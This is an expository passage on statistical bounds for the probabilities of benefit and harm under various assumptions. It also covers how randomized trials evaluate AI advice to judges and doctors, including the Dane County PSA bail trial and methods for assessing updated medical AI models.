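To see why, suppose that some doctors match the policy and the rest do only as well as treating nobody. Usual care then averages the two, and its position between $q$ and $p$ gives the share of visits with the better doctors. In the example, where we can take the patients' choices to be their doctors' decisions, this share is at most 75%. Shahn and Stensrud give a less encouraging case, in which the average effect is 25 points but usual care is only 5 points better than treating nobody. At most 20% of visits can be with doctors who match the policy. If doctors treat 75% of patients, at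 most 17% of visits can be with doctors who beat the policy by 5 points. If they treat 79%, the limit falls to 10%, because doctors who treat nearly everyone can't differ much from the policy.

These are upper limits, so they do not show that such doctors exist. They also rely on the assumption that the kinds of patients a doctor sees are unrelated to how that doctor decides. That assumption would fail if academic hospitals attracted patients who benefit more from treatment and also had doctors who treat more aggressively.

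### Assumptions that narrow the bounds further

Narrowing the bounds further requires assumptions about how people choose or respond. The results below show how several of these assumptions affect $P(H)$ in Watson and Beckers's example. The figures for limited confounding and limited predictability come from applying their formulas to illustrative values.

| Assumption | $P(H)$ | When these data would refute it |
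|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 16% | – |
| The drug makes nobody worse off | 0% | never; 42% survival in the records is between 21% and 49% |
| The drug lowers nobody's chance of survival | 0% to 11.5% | never; same test |
| Everyone's chance of taking the drug is within 40 points of the average | 0% to 13.9% | if the limit were below 37 points |
| Every individual chance is between 5% and 95% | 3.4% to 11.3% | if the margin were above 8.5% |
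| The two potential outcomes are not negatively related among takers or among non-takers | 0% to 8.4% | never |

### Monotonicity

The strongest assumption is monotonicity, which means that the treatment makes no individual worse off. It may be reasonable for a text message reminding people of an appointment, since some would otherwise forget and few would stay away because of the message. It is much harder to accept for a toxic drug or a major operation.

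Under monotonicity, $P(B)$ equals the average effect, so the trial alone identifies it as 28%. But using monotonicity to measure harm is circular, because it sets $P(H)$ to zero by assumption.

The data can refute it. If the treatment never hurts anyone, people who choose for themselves must do at least as well as they would if nobody were treated, and no better than they would if everyone were:

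$$q \le m \le p.$$

The men in Mueller and Pearl's example fail this test, because 70% survive when they choose for themselves and only 49% would survive if they all took the drug. Trials that record people's characteristics can also refute monotonicity. Kallus refuted it for the switch between job-counseling programs by finding that the lower bound on harm was above zero.

Passing the test does not confirm monotonicity. Confirming it requires an upper bound of zero on $P(H)$, as for the women in the example. Mueller and Pearl call the conditions for such a bound "pathological".

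### Stochastic monotonicity

Watson and Beckers replace monotonicity with a weaker assumption, stochastic monotonicity, for cases where chance partly determines the outcome. Under this assumption, the treatment lowers no individual's chance of a good outcome. Suppose that, given everything about a patient, she has a 20% chance of surviving without a drug and a 50% chance with it. The drug is clearly good for her, and her case satisfies the assumption.

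But her probability of harm is not zero. Watson and Beckers treat her two potential outcomes as separate random draws, so there is a 20% × 50% = 10% chance that she would survive without the drug and die with it. $P(H)$ now includes such bad luck and no longer measures the share of people with a fixed "harmed" type. Even a pill that does nothing has a $P(H)$ of 25% among people with a 50% chance of survival.

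For a group with success rates $b$ with the treatment and $c$ without it, the upper bound on harm becomes

$$\frac{c\,(1-b)}{c+1-b}.$$

This is 8.6% for takers and 18.3% for non-takers, or 11.5% overall. Applying the formula to the whole trial, without the records, gives 14.9%.

The worst case behind the 11.5% is strange because all of the harm occurs among people whose chances of survival the drug does not change. Among takers, 30% survive only with the drug, and the other 70% have a one-in-seven chance of survival with or without it. Among non-takers, 23% survive only with the drug, and the rest have a 61% chance either way.

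The improvement from 16% to 11.5% depends heavily on the assumption that each person's two outcomes are drawn separately. Suppose every taker has a 40% chance of survival with the drug and a 10% chance without it, so the drug lowers no taker's chance. If the two outcomes could be linked in any way, the 10% who would survive without the drug could all be among the 60% who would die with it, and the upper bound for takers would still be 10%. The same argument applies to non-takers. Someone who thinks a patient's luck would carry over from one action to the other in some unknown way therefore has no reason to accept the 11.5% figure.

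The data cannot distinguish stochastic monotonicity from strict monotonicity, because both require that the average effect not be negative among takers or among non-takers. A negative average effect in either group refutes both assumptions, but meeting the requirement does not prove either one. Watson and Beckers also prove that stochastic monotonicity can at most halve the upper bound on harm, but even a smaller reduction can settle a treatment decision that the wider bounds leave open.

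### Limits on confounding

Another option is to assume a limit on how strongly people's choices depend on unrecorded facts about them. Watson and Beckers call this soft exogeneity. Under this assumption, each person's chance of taking the treatment, given everything about them, is within $\delta$ of the overall share who take it. If $\delta$ is zero, choice is as good as random. If 70% of patients take a drug and $\delta$ is 10 points, every patient had a 60% to 80% chance of taking it, whatever their symptoms or their doctor's views.

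Assuming that choice depends only weakly on people's hidden traits narrows the bounds, even though the records are useful only because choice is not random. Under this assumption, those traits must make a large difference to outcomes to produce the observed gap between takers and non-takers. People with the same hidden traits are then more alike in their outcomes, which leaves less room for undetected harm.

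In the example, $\delta$ must be at least 37 points. Only a third of the 21% of patients who would survive without the drug took it, so at least some of them had a one-in-three chance or less of taking it, compared with the average of 70%. With $\delta$ at 40 points, the upper bound on harm is 13.9%. This is a modest improvement, and the assumption still allows very strong confounding.

### Limits on how predictable people are

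Watson and Beckers's margin condition requires that nobody's choice or outcome be certain, even given everything about them. With a margin of 5%, every patient has at least a 5% chance of taking the drug and at least a 5% chance of avoiding it. Whether or not they take it, they also have at least a 5% chance of surviving and at least a 5% chance of dying.

In the example, this puts $P(H)$ between 3.4% and 11.3%. The lower bound is above zero because the outcomes with and without the drug are assumed to be independent, not because of any evidence that the drug hurts people. If every patient has some chance of dying with the drug and some chance of surviving without it, independence implies some chance that both are true of the same patient, which counts as harm.

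The takers' average chance of survival without the drug is 10%, so a margin above 10% is impossible. The full test, which also accounts for the margin on people's choices, rules out margins above 8.5%. A margin below this limit could still be too large. Watson and Beckers warn that their tests only check whether some population would fit both the data and the assumption. If the true population does not satisfy the assumption, the interval can miss the true $P(H)$. They suggest reporting the bounds for a range of margins, so that readers can see how much the bounds depend on the margin chosen.

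### Two tests with known answers

To see how much these limits help, Watson and Beckers fitted simple models to real data. This gave them realistic populations for which they knew the true answer. They then hid one variable and calculated the bounds.

The Adult dataset has records on 48,842 people. The treatment was having at least a bachelor's degree, the outcome was earning over \$50,000, and the hidden variable was being above or below age 45. The interval for $P(B)$ was 16.1 points wide with no assumptions and 3.0 points wide with the true margin of 12.2%. The interval for $P(H)$ shrank by the same amount, because the trial and records together fix the difference between $P(B)$ and $P(H)$.

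An analyst would not know the true margin, however, and the data alone would be consistent with any value up to about 15.9%. Watson and Beckers also call the 12.2% optimistic, because age is not the only factor that affects both education and income. Adding more hidden causes would make individuals more predictable and the true margin smaller.

The other dataset came from JOBS II, a randomized trial of a job-search program for unemployed workers in Michigan. The trial offered the program to 1,249 people, 54% of whom attended, and had a control group of 552. The treatment was the offer, the outcome was whether a person's depressive symptoms were above or below the median, and the hidden variable was their initial level of depression. In the fitted model, nobody's chance of getting an offer differed from the average by more than about 1.25 percentage points. Adding this limit as an assumption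 made the intervals about 40% narrower.

This was a very favorable test for soft exogeneity, because the trial had assigned the offers at random. Records of ordinary choices may not allow a limit close to 1.25 points, as the drug example shows. Both tests also treat the success rates as known exactly. In a sample the size of JOBS II, chance alone could easily produce differences of a point or more.

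Watson and Beckers also ran simulations with 18 invented populations. With the true limits, the margin condition narrowed the interval for $P(B)$ by a median of 44% and soft exogeneity narrowed it by a median of 28%, and every interval contained the true value. The reductions ranged from about 16% to 68%.

### Positively related outcomes

Doctors may find it easier to judge the assumption that people who would do well without the treatment are at least as likely as others to do well with it. This means that the correlation $r$ between the two potential outcomes is not negative. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* argues that this assumption is usually mild in medicine, because a patient's general health affects both outcomes.

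For the 49% and 21% trial, this assumption limits harm to at most 10.7%, the rate we would get if the outcomes were unrelated. If we make the assumption separately for takers and non-takers in Watson and Beckers's records, the upper bound falls to 8.4%.

A trial alone can never refute the assumption that the two outcomes are unrelated, because unrelated outcomes fit any pair of success rates, but adding records sometimes can. For the men in Mueller and Pearl's example, $P(H)$ is 21%, more than the 10.7% it would be if their two outcomes were unrelated, so the outcomes must be negatively related. This could happen in practice when the treatment and the alternative suit different patients. For instance, two antibiotics may work against different bacteria, so that patients who fail to recover with one would recover with the other.

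At the other extreme, $r$ can be at most about 0.53 in this trial, and $P(H)$ is zero only at that value. Believing that the drug harms nobody therefore requires believing that the two outcomes are as closely related as the trial allows. This relationship has to be stronger when the average effect is weaker.

*Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* applies the assumption to records of 5,735 critically ill patients, 2,184 of whom had a catheter inserted into the pulmonary artery within a day of entering intensive care. After adjusting for 72 characteristics, the paper estimates that the procedure lowered 30-day survival by 5.5 percentage points. The estimated share of patients harmed was between 7.4% and 29.0%, and ruling out a negative correlation reduced the upper bound to 20.7%. All of these estimates depend on unconfoundedness. If doctors used the catheter on sicker patients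 for reasons that the 72 characteristics don't capture, the procedure could look more harmful than it is.

For outcomes on a scale, the correlation determines $P(H)$ if the two potential outcomes jointly follow a bell curve, but not in general. In the earlier case, where the treatment raises the mean by half a standard deviation, the Makarov bounds allow harm of up to about 80%. Assuming a joint bell curve lowers this upper bound to 40%, and ruling out a negative correlation lowers it further to 36%. Most of the narrowing comes from the assumption of a joint bell curve, which no trial can check.

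### When there are only records

Sometimes there is no trial, and an unrecorded trait affects both who gets the treatment and how they fare. *Bounding the Probabilities of Benefit and Harm Through Sensitivity Parameters and Proxies* (Peña, 2023) gives an invented example in which survival and treatment rates differ between a majority and a minority group, but the law forbids recording which group a person belongs to. In the records, 24% of people get the treatment. From the records alone, $P(B)$ could be anywhere from 0% to 78%, and $P(H)$ anywhere from 0% to 22%.

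In Peña's method, the analyst guesses the highest and lowest success rates that any hidden group could have under each action. These guesses are called sensitivity parameters. Suppose the analyst is confident that no group has a survival rate above 40% without treatment. Then at most 40% of the treated people, or 9.6% of the population, would have survived untreated. Another 8.4% of the population went untreated and survived. So at most 18% of the population would survive if nobody got the treatment, which means the treatment can harm at most 18%.

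The data limit these guesses only loosely. In this example, 11% of untreated people survive, so the highest survival rate in any group must be at least 11%, but the records don't show how much higher it might be. Peña argues that analysts can think about survival rates in real groups more easily than about what would have happened to people under another action. If analysts have a rough idea of all the parameters, the interval for $P(B)$ in the example narrows to 15%–65%.

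Peña's other method uses a proxy, a recorded variable that partly reveals the hidden trait. In the example, the proxy is whether a person sought help for an unrelated illness in the past year, which 80% of the majority and 30% of the minority did. The proxy lowers the upper bound on $P(B)$ from 78% to 45% without any guesses about survival rates. It does not lower the upper bound on $P(H)$, because in this example it gives only a minimum for survival without treatment and a maximum for survival with it, and lowering that bound would require the opposite.

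The method compares how treatment and survival vary with the proxy. The records can show which of its formulas apply, but not whether the hidden trait has only two values or whether the proxy is related to treatment and survival only through that trait. The bounds may be wrong if seeking help for other illnesses itself makes people more likely to be offered the treatment. Peña generated 100,000 random populations that satisfied these conditions. The proxy narrowed the bounds on $P(B)$ in 70% of them, where the interval shrank by an average of 17 percentage points.

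## Running a trial of AI advice to human decision-makers

Many AI systems only give advice, and a judge, doctor or caseworker makes the decision. To evaluate such a system, we compare cases where the decision-maker sees the advice with cases where they do not.

### Selective labels

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge either accepts a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or requires cash bail. We call these options "release" and "bail", although some people pay their bail and go free, and some with a signature bond stay in jail because another authority wants them held.

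The judge can make two kinds of mistake. A false negative is releasing someone who then commits a new crime. A false positive is setting bail for someone who would not have committed a new crime if released. Court records show the false negatives but not the false positives, because nobody sees how a person given bail would have behaved if released.

The decision determines which outcomes we see, which is called the selective labels problem. We can't solve it by studying only the people released, because the judge chose them, perhaps for unrecorded reasons. Studies that use expert ratings, such as Wu and colleagues' benchmark, avoid the problem because the experts also rate actions that nobody took. But in a trial with real arrestees or patients, we see only what happened after the action that was taken.

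### Showing the advice at random

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), avoid much of the problem by randomizing whether the judge in each case sees the AI's recommendation. The judge always makes the decision.

The design also requires that the advice affect the outcome only through the decision. This assumption would fail if arrestees behaved differently because the judge told them what the AI had recommended. It could also fail if the advice changed something the analyst did not count as part of the decision, such as how closely the court monitors a released person. As in other trials, the advice given in one case must not affect the decision or outcome in another. The analyst does not need to know why the judge made each decision, which is a major advantage over methods that assume unconfounded decisions.

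Every case falls into one of four cells.

| | Would stay out of trouble if released | Would commit a new crime if released |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge releases** | correct, visible | false negative, visible |
| **Judge sets bail** | false positive, hidden | correct, hidden |

We can't calculate the judge's error rate in either arm because we don't know how the people given bail divide between the two hidden cells. But random assignment gives both arms the same share of people in the left column, apart from chance differences. So if the advice raises the share of people who are released and stay out of trouble by two percentage points, it must lower the share of false positives by two points.

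Let $S$ be the share of all cases in which the judge releases someone who stays out of trouble, and $N$ the share in which the judge releases someone who commits a new crime. With subscripts 1 for advice shown and 0 for advice withheld,

$$\text{change in error rate} = (N_1 - N_0) - (S_1 - S_0).$$

All four quantities can be observed. The calculation below for Dane County uses the counts in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, which analyzed a slightly older version of the data.

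| Share of cases | Advice withheld (943) | Advice shown (948) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 points |
| Released, new crime (false negatives) | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 points |
| Bail | 25.2% | 25.6% | +0.4 points |
| False positives | 0% to 25.2% | 0% to 25.6% | −0.7 points |
| **Error rate** | 22.4% to 47.6% | 21.3% to 46.9% | **−1.7 points** |

Each error rate could lie within a range of about 25 percentage points, but the data give a single estimate of the difference between them. That estimate has a sampling error of about plus or minus 7 points, so these counts are consistent with advice that improves the judge's decisions, has no effect or makes them worse.

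### The Dane County results

The advice came from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring formula that many US courts use. It takes a person's age and eight or so facts about their criminal history and current charge, and scores the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime, with a separate flag for violent crime. It does not use race or gender. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Court staff gave the judge the PSA if the last digit of the case number was even.

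Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed 1,891 first-arrest cases. Without seeing the PSA, the judge disagreed with its recommendation in about 30% of cases. Showing the judge the PSA raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. The PSA was harsher than the judge, recommending bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge set it in about 25%. Since the bail rate hardly changed when the judge saw the PSA, the advice mostly affected who got bail rather than how many people did.

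Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the PSA did not significantly change false positives, false negatives or the overall error rate, either for all arrestees or for men, women, white or non-white arrestees separately. They also searched for a rule about when to show the PSA. The best rule was to show it only in cases with the violence flag and fairly high scores for both other risks, which lowered the error rate by just one percentage point.

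The paper appeared in September 2025, but these data are interim. They cover the first 12 months of the trial's 30-month enrollment period and about 40% of its cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) had already summarized the results of the full trial. The PSA moved decisions modestly toward its recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. But 28% of people in the PSA group committed a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other group, not a significant difference. The PSA also had no significant effect on missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or racial fairness.

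Danser and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. The PSA did not predict risk well in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only somewhat more often than people with low scores. Bail also seemed to have little effect, since they estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave on a signature bond but not with bail. If this is right, even perfect advice could not have prevented much crime.

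### What would happen if the AI decided alone

The trial had no arm in which the PSA made the decisions, but we can calculate what it would have recommended in every case. An earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), gives these counts for the 943 cases in which the judge did not see the PSA.

| | PSA recommends release | PSA recommends bail |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge releases** | 510 | 195 |
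| **Judge sets bail** | 89 | 149 |

When the judge and the PSA agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so only the 284 cases where they disagree affect the comparison between them. In 195 of these, the judge released the person, so we know the PSA was right if the person committed a new crime and the judge was right otherwise. In the other 89, the judge set bail, and we never learn what the person would have done if released, so the PSA could be right about all, some or none of them.

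The difference in error rates is therefore not identified, but we can bound it. If 137 of the 195 stayed out of trouble, matching the rate among all released people in the older data, the PSA would make 137 false positives that the judge avoided. It could avoid at most 89 that the judge made, so it would have more false positives overall. Counting both kinds of error, the PSA would be wrong about 137 of the 195 and the judge about 58, a difference of 79. The 89 hidden cases could add or remove up to 89 errors, so the PSA could make anywhere from 10 fewer errors than the judge to 168 more.

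The published results follow the same pattern. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would produce substantially more false positives than the judge, with no significant difference in false negatives. The PSA's overall error rate was significantly higher than the judge's only for non-white arrestees. For arrestees as a whole, the judge's decisions were better than the PSA's if a false positive was at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. Below that ratio, the comparison was inconclusive.

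Their bounds are sharp and somewhat narrower than those in the example because they use both arms of the trial. A judge who saw the PSA set bail against its recommendation in 7.4% of cases, compared with 9.4% when the judge did not see it, so fewer of the relevant outcomes were hidden.

The same method can test any other system whose recommendation we can compute for each case. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the language model Llama3 the information that the PSA uses and asked it to choose between release and bail. Llama3 also produced substantially more false positives than the judge in every group of arrestees, with no significant difference in false negatives. Llama3 is far behind current models, so this result is weak evidence about what a language model could do today.

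How much we can learn from a trial about the AI alone depends on how often people choose the option that hides the outcome. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trial of the PSA in Utah, with 9,855 first-arrest cases. In 52.7% of all the cases where judges did not see the PSA, it recommended release but the judge set bail. By the same reasoning, the PSA's error rate in that arm could be anywhere from about 49 percentage points lower than the judges' to 56 points higher. Although this trial is five times as large as the one in Dane County, without further assumptions we can learn almost nothing from it about how the PSA would perform if it decided alone.

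### Wrong decisions and harmed people

These error rates depend on one potential outcome, what the person would do if released. They count wrong decisions, not people harmed. To count harm, we also need to know what the person would do if given bail. If we treat bail as the action and staying out of trouble as the good outcome, the four response types are as follows.

| Response type | If released | If given bail | How the error rate counts bail | What bail does |
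|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome either way ("safe") | no crime | no crime | wrong | prevents nothing |
| Helped ("preventable") | crime | no crime | correct | prevents a crime |
| Bad outcome either way ("risky") | crime | crime | correct | prevents nothing |
| Harmed ("backlash") | no crime | crime | wrong | causes a crime |

Bail for a "risky" person counts as correct even though it achieves nothing. Bail for a "backlash" person, who might turn to crime after struggling to raise the money, counts the same as unnecessary bail for a "safe" one. The labels are also based only on crime. Someone who sits in jail but would have committed no crime if released is clearly worse off, yet both outcomes count as good.

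Like an average effect of zero, an unchanged error rate can also hide some decisions that the advice corrected and others that it spoiled.

In the full trial, 72% of people stayed out of trouble when the judge could see the PSA and 73% when the judge could not. Ignoring sampling error, the usual bounds put $P(H)$, the share of people harmed by showing the advice, between 1% and 28%. Danser and colleagues' estimate about bail would narrow this range a lot. If the advice affects behavior only through bail, and bail changes the behavior of only 5% of people, then $P(B)$ and $P(H)$ add up to at most 5%. Since $P(H)$ is one percentage point higher than $P(B)$, it can be at most 3%. However, Danser and colleagues call their estimate uncertain.

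### Sorting arrestees by both outcomes

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* analyzed the Dane County trial by response type before Ben-Michael and colleagues did. It examines whether the PSA makes the judge more likely to set bail for "preventable" people and less likely to set it for "safe" ones.

This requires monotonicity, which here means that bail never causes anyone to commit a crime, so the "backlash" type does not exist. The assumption is plausible if bail keeps people in jail, where they have fewer chances to offend, but the paper acknowledges that the financial strain of bail could lead some people to commit crimes.

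With monotonicity and the trial's design, we can tell the direction of the PSA's effect on each type. The decision doesn't change whether "safe" or "risky" people commit a crime, so if the PSA lowers the crime rate, more "preventable" people must have gotten bail. Everyone who is released and commits no crime is "safe", and everyone who gets bail and still commits a crime is "risky". We can calculate these changes from the trial's counts.

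| Type | Extra bail decisions when the PSA was shown, as a share of all cases | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Preventable | +0.7 points | ±4.0 points |
| Safe | −0.7 points | ±4.5 points |
| Risky | +0.4 points | ±2.1 points |

The first two changes are in the right direction, but all three are too small to distinguish from chance.

To express them as effects within each type, we need to know how common the types are. To work this out, the paper assumes unconfoundedness. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, the share who are "safe" then equals the share of released people who commit no crime, and the share who are "risky" equals the share of people given bail who commit one. The rest are "preventable".

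If we apply this to the raw counts, as though the judge had set bail at random, about 71% of people are "safe", 23% are "risky" and 6% are "preventable". The last figure is close to Danser and colleagues' 5%. But if the judge sets bail for people who are more likely to offend, the raw counts understate how many crimes bail prevents. The paper adjusts for recorded characteristics, but the judge sometimes also heard about a person's job, family and ties to the area. The researchers did not have this information, so the paper includes a sensitivity analysis for it.

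The trial found that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. There was some suggestive evidence that it made the judge more lenient toward women of every type and stricter toward "risky" men, which would widen an existing gender gap. The PSA had no substantial effect on racial differences. Only 400 of the 1,891 arrestees were women, and the data were preliminary.

Unconfoundedness is easier to defend in the Utah trial because judges there decided from paper files without a hearing, and Imai and colleagues obtained those files, including the police officer's written account of each arrest. They adjust for that account using a language model's internal representation of its text. They also allow for the "backlash" type.

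The method scores each decision by adding a value for what happens and a value for what would have happened under the other decision. For example, bail might score worse if the person would have stayed out of trouble if released. Because the two values are added, the average score depends only on how people behave under each decision separately, which the data identify under unconfoundedness. The score can't include an extra penalty for cases where bail leads to a crime that release would have avoided. Counting the people harmed requires knowing how often that combination occurs, which unconfounded records do not identify.

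### When users get used to the advice

A patient in a drug trial usually gets the new drug once, but a doctor may see an AI's advice hundreds of times. The doctor may learn when to trust it, start accepting it without thinking, or get tired of alerts and ignore them. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic advice, 149 of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes in behavior.

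Suppose a doctor's accuracy depends on past use of an AI as follows.

| Past use | Today | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Never | no advice | 70% |
| Never | advice | 78% |
| Always | advice | 74% |
| Always | no advice | 65% |

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, which we can read off the table:

- The immediate effect is the gain from seeing the advice for the first time, here 8 points.
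- The habituation effect is the change in assisted decisions after repeated use, here a loss of 4 points.
- The global effect is the difference between always having the advice and never having it, here a gain of 4 points. It equals the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.
- The skilling effect is the change in unassisted decisions after repeated use, here a loss of 5 points.

Many trials, including the one in Dane County, randomize each case, so the same person decides some cases with advice and some without. If getting advice on some cases changes the doctor's habits as much as constant use would, the trial will compare 74% with 65% and show a gain of 9 points, when the hospital would gain only 4. The trial measures how much worse a doctor who has come to rely on the AI does without it, rather than how much better off patients are because the hospital introduced it.

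Bias can arise even if unassisted skill stays the same, because a doctor who sees advice in half of cases may adapt to it less than one who sees it in every case. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can happen through growing overreliance, alert fatigue, or doctors gradually learning when the AI is right. The Dane County researchers tested whether earlier cases affected later ones and found no effect, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect one.

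Wang and Baiocchi propose randomizing the decision-makers instead. Some always get the advice, some never do, and others start or stop getting it at different, randomly chosen times. Comparing people who have just started with people who have not started yet estimates the immediate effect, and comparing people who have just stopped with people who never had advice estimates the skilling effect. The design avoids the bias but gives noisier estimates and needs many decision-makers. Their illustration uses 20 decision-makers over five periods, which would be hard to arrange in a small court.

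The same patient could benefit from AI advice while the doctor still checks it, but be harmed by it once the doctor has used the AI long enough to stop checking. A measured $P(H)$ therefore applies to users at a particular stage of experience with the AI.

### When advice replaces a test

Correct advice can also make decisions worse if it leads people to gather less information. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study this in *Does AI Help or Harm?* with a mathematical model of a doctor who can run tests before deciding on treatment. Tests take effort, so the doctor runs them only when they seem worth it.

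In their example, 10% of patients are severely ill and gain 3 units of health from treatment. Another 30% are mildly ill and gain 1 unit. The remaining 60% have a condition that makes the treatment dangerous, and they lose 3 units. An AI always tells the doctor correctly whether the patient is severely ill. The treatment rates below come from solving the model with these numbers.

| Patients | Share | Effect of treatment | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
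|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 10% | +3 | 86% | 100% |
| Mildly ill | 30% | +1 | 44% | 0% |
| Treatment is dangerous | 60% | −3 | 1% | 0% |
| **Average health gain** | | | **0.364** | **0.300** |

Without the AI, the doctor tests patients because missing a severe illness would do serious harm, and the tests also identify many of the mildly ill. With the AI, the doctor treats the severely ill at once. Treatment would hurt two in three of the remaining patients, and finding the others is no longer worth the effort. The doctor therefore stops testing and treats none of these remaining patients, and the average health gain falls by 17.6%.

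The AI harms the mildly ill patients who would have been treated without it, and $P(H)$ is about 13.3%. It helps the severely ill patients whom the doctor would have missed and the few patients whom the doctor would have treated by mistake, and $P(B)$ is only 2.3%. The doctor is still better off with the AI after the cost of testing, and might sincerely recommend it to colleagues.

Chen and colleagues prove that this cannot happen to the average when there are only two possible conditions, such as ill and healthy. With three or more, whether it can happen depends on the stakes and the cost of information. They also show that whenever some advice lowers decision quality, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first worsens decisions and then improves them. Upgrading an AI could therefore hurt patients even if its advice becomes more informative.

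This is a theoretical result about a perfectly rational doctor, and it does not show how often the problem occurs in hospitals. But it gives researchers a reason to record which tests doctors order as well as the final treatment. In a clinical trial, a drop in testing among patients the AI labels low-risk would show where to look for people made worse off, even if average outcomes improved.

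## Evaluating a new or updated model without a new trial

A developer can finish an updated model before the trial of the previous version has ended. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that hospitals keep retraining models on their own data, while a recent trial of extra MRI scans for breast cancer screening needed thousands of participants. A trial of that size would be too expensive to run for every version. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes adaptive platform trials, which add new versions as extra arms under a single protocol and drop old ones, but each new arm still needs patients.

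Researchers can learn more from an old trial about a new AI model than about a new drug, because they can run the model on the trial patients' records and see what it would have recommended for each patient. They still don't know how those patients would have fared if their doctors had received those recommendations.

### Reusing outcomes where the models agree

Nercessian and colleagues reuse the outcomes of patients whom both the old and new models flag as high-risk, and recruit new patients mainly from those only the new model flags. They tried this with Mirai, which predicts breast cancer risk from mammograms. An older model from the same team had flagged 46.6% of the patients in Mirai's top 5% for risk. In simulated screening trials, reusing data cut the number of new participants by the same percentage and saved over \$2.8 million. Another older model, which the team had trained to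 assess breast density instead of cancer risk, flagged only 2.5% of Mirai's highest-risk patients, so reusing its data would have saved very little.

This design assumes that the same recommendation leads to the same outcome, whichever model makes it. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, had already proposed a framework without that assumption. Doctors learn how far to trust a model, and one who has dealt with a week of false alarms may ignore an alert that she would have acted on if it had come from a better model. In this framework, a patient's outcome depends on the model's output and also on its overall performance, such as its accuracy. Chen and Oberst make three assumptions:

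- For a given output, better model performance leaves no patient worse off.
- One output is neutral, such as raising no alert. Users who get it act as they would without a model, so its effect doesn't depend on performance.
- Outcomes have a known minimum and maximum.

Suppose a trial compared no alerts with a model that raises a sepsis alert when a patient's risk score is above 60. A hospital now wants to raise the cutoff to 70, which makes the alerts more precise. Patients who score below 70 will get no alert, and the control arm shows how such patients do without one. Patients above 70 got alerts in the trial, and they should do at least as well when the alerts come from a more precise model. The trial therefore gives a useful lower bound on survival. If the hospital lowers the cutoff to 50 instead, patients who score between 50 and 60 will get alerts, but no patient in that range got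 one in either arm. For them, the framework allows any survival rate from 0% to 100%.

Chen and Oberst prove that nobody can tighten their bounds without further assumptions. Even so, the bounds can settle a choice between two untried models. Chen and Oberst simulated four equal groups of patients, whose risk of disease was 90%, 70%, 60% and 50%. An alert raised survival by about 10 percentage points in the first group, because doctors were already watching the obvious cases, and by about 50 points in the others. These figures follow from the formulas behind the simulation:

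| Model | Alerts for | Accuracy | Survival | Bounds from the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried 1 | group 2 | 42.5% | 43.6% | – |
| Tried 2 | groups 3 and 4 | 37.5% | 56.9% | – |
| New A | groups 2, 3 and 4 | 47.5% | 71.1% | 70.4% to 82.5% |
| New B | groups 1 and 2 | 62.5% | 48.1% | 36.1% to 62.5% |

Model B is much better at predicting the disease, but half of its alerts go to patients who gain little from them. The lower bound for A is above the upper bound for B, so apart from sampling error, the old trial shows that A would save more patients. The trial could show this because its two models had alerted different groups. Chen and Oberst recommend including several models in a trial for this reason, and because their first assumption can only be tested by comparing models.

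### Adding whether the prediction was right

Chen and Oberst's method does not account for whether a new alert would have been correct. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) uses this information. Its method needs the true label for each person in the trial, such as a diagnosis doctors later confirmed, and assumes that the prediction did not affect the label.

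Let $Y(\hat z, m)$ be a person's outcome if the user sees prediction $\hat z$ from a model whose performance on similar people is $m$. Let $z$ be the true label, $z'$ any wrong prediction and $z_0$ the neutral prediction. Zhang and colleagues assume the following.

**Counterfactual correctness.** A correct prediction leaves no individual worse off than a wrong one would, whatever the performance of the two models:

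$$Y(z, m) \ge Y(z', m').$$

**Performance monotonicity.** Users rely more on models that perform better. This helps people when the prediction is right and hurts them when it is wrong. If $m < m'$, then

$$Y(z, m) \le Y(z, m') \quad\text{and}\quad Y(z', m) \ge Y(z', m').$$

**Neutral prediction.** If the model makes the neutral prediction, its performance makes no difference: $Y(z_0, m) = Y(z_0, m')$.

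As before, outcomes must also have a known minimum and maximum. The second assumption is more realistic than Chen and Oberst's version, in which better performance never hurts anyone. A doctor who trusts a model is more likely to follow it when it is wrong.

If the trial included at least two models, researchers can test each assumption by comparing average outcomes between arms. The control arm counts as a model that always makes the neutral prediction.

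| Assumption | Patients to compare | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual correctness | One model is right about them and the other is wrong | They do worse in the arm with the right model |
| Performance monotonicity | Both models make the same prediction, but one performs better on such patients | They do worse with the better model when the prediction is right, or better with it when the prediction is wrong |
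| Neutral prediction | Both models make the neutral prediction, and the true label is the same | Their outcomes differ between the arms |

Passing these tests does not prove the assumptions. They must also hold for the new model, which no trial has tested. If an assumption fails, an analyst can drop it and use the worst and best possible outcomes for the patients it covered, which gives wider but still valid bounds.

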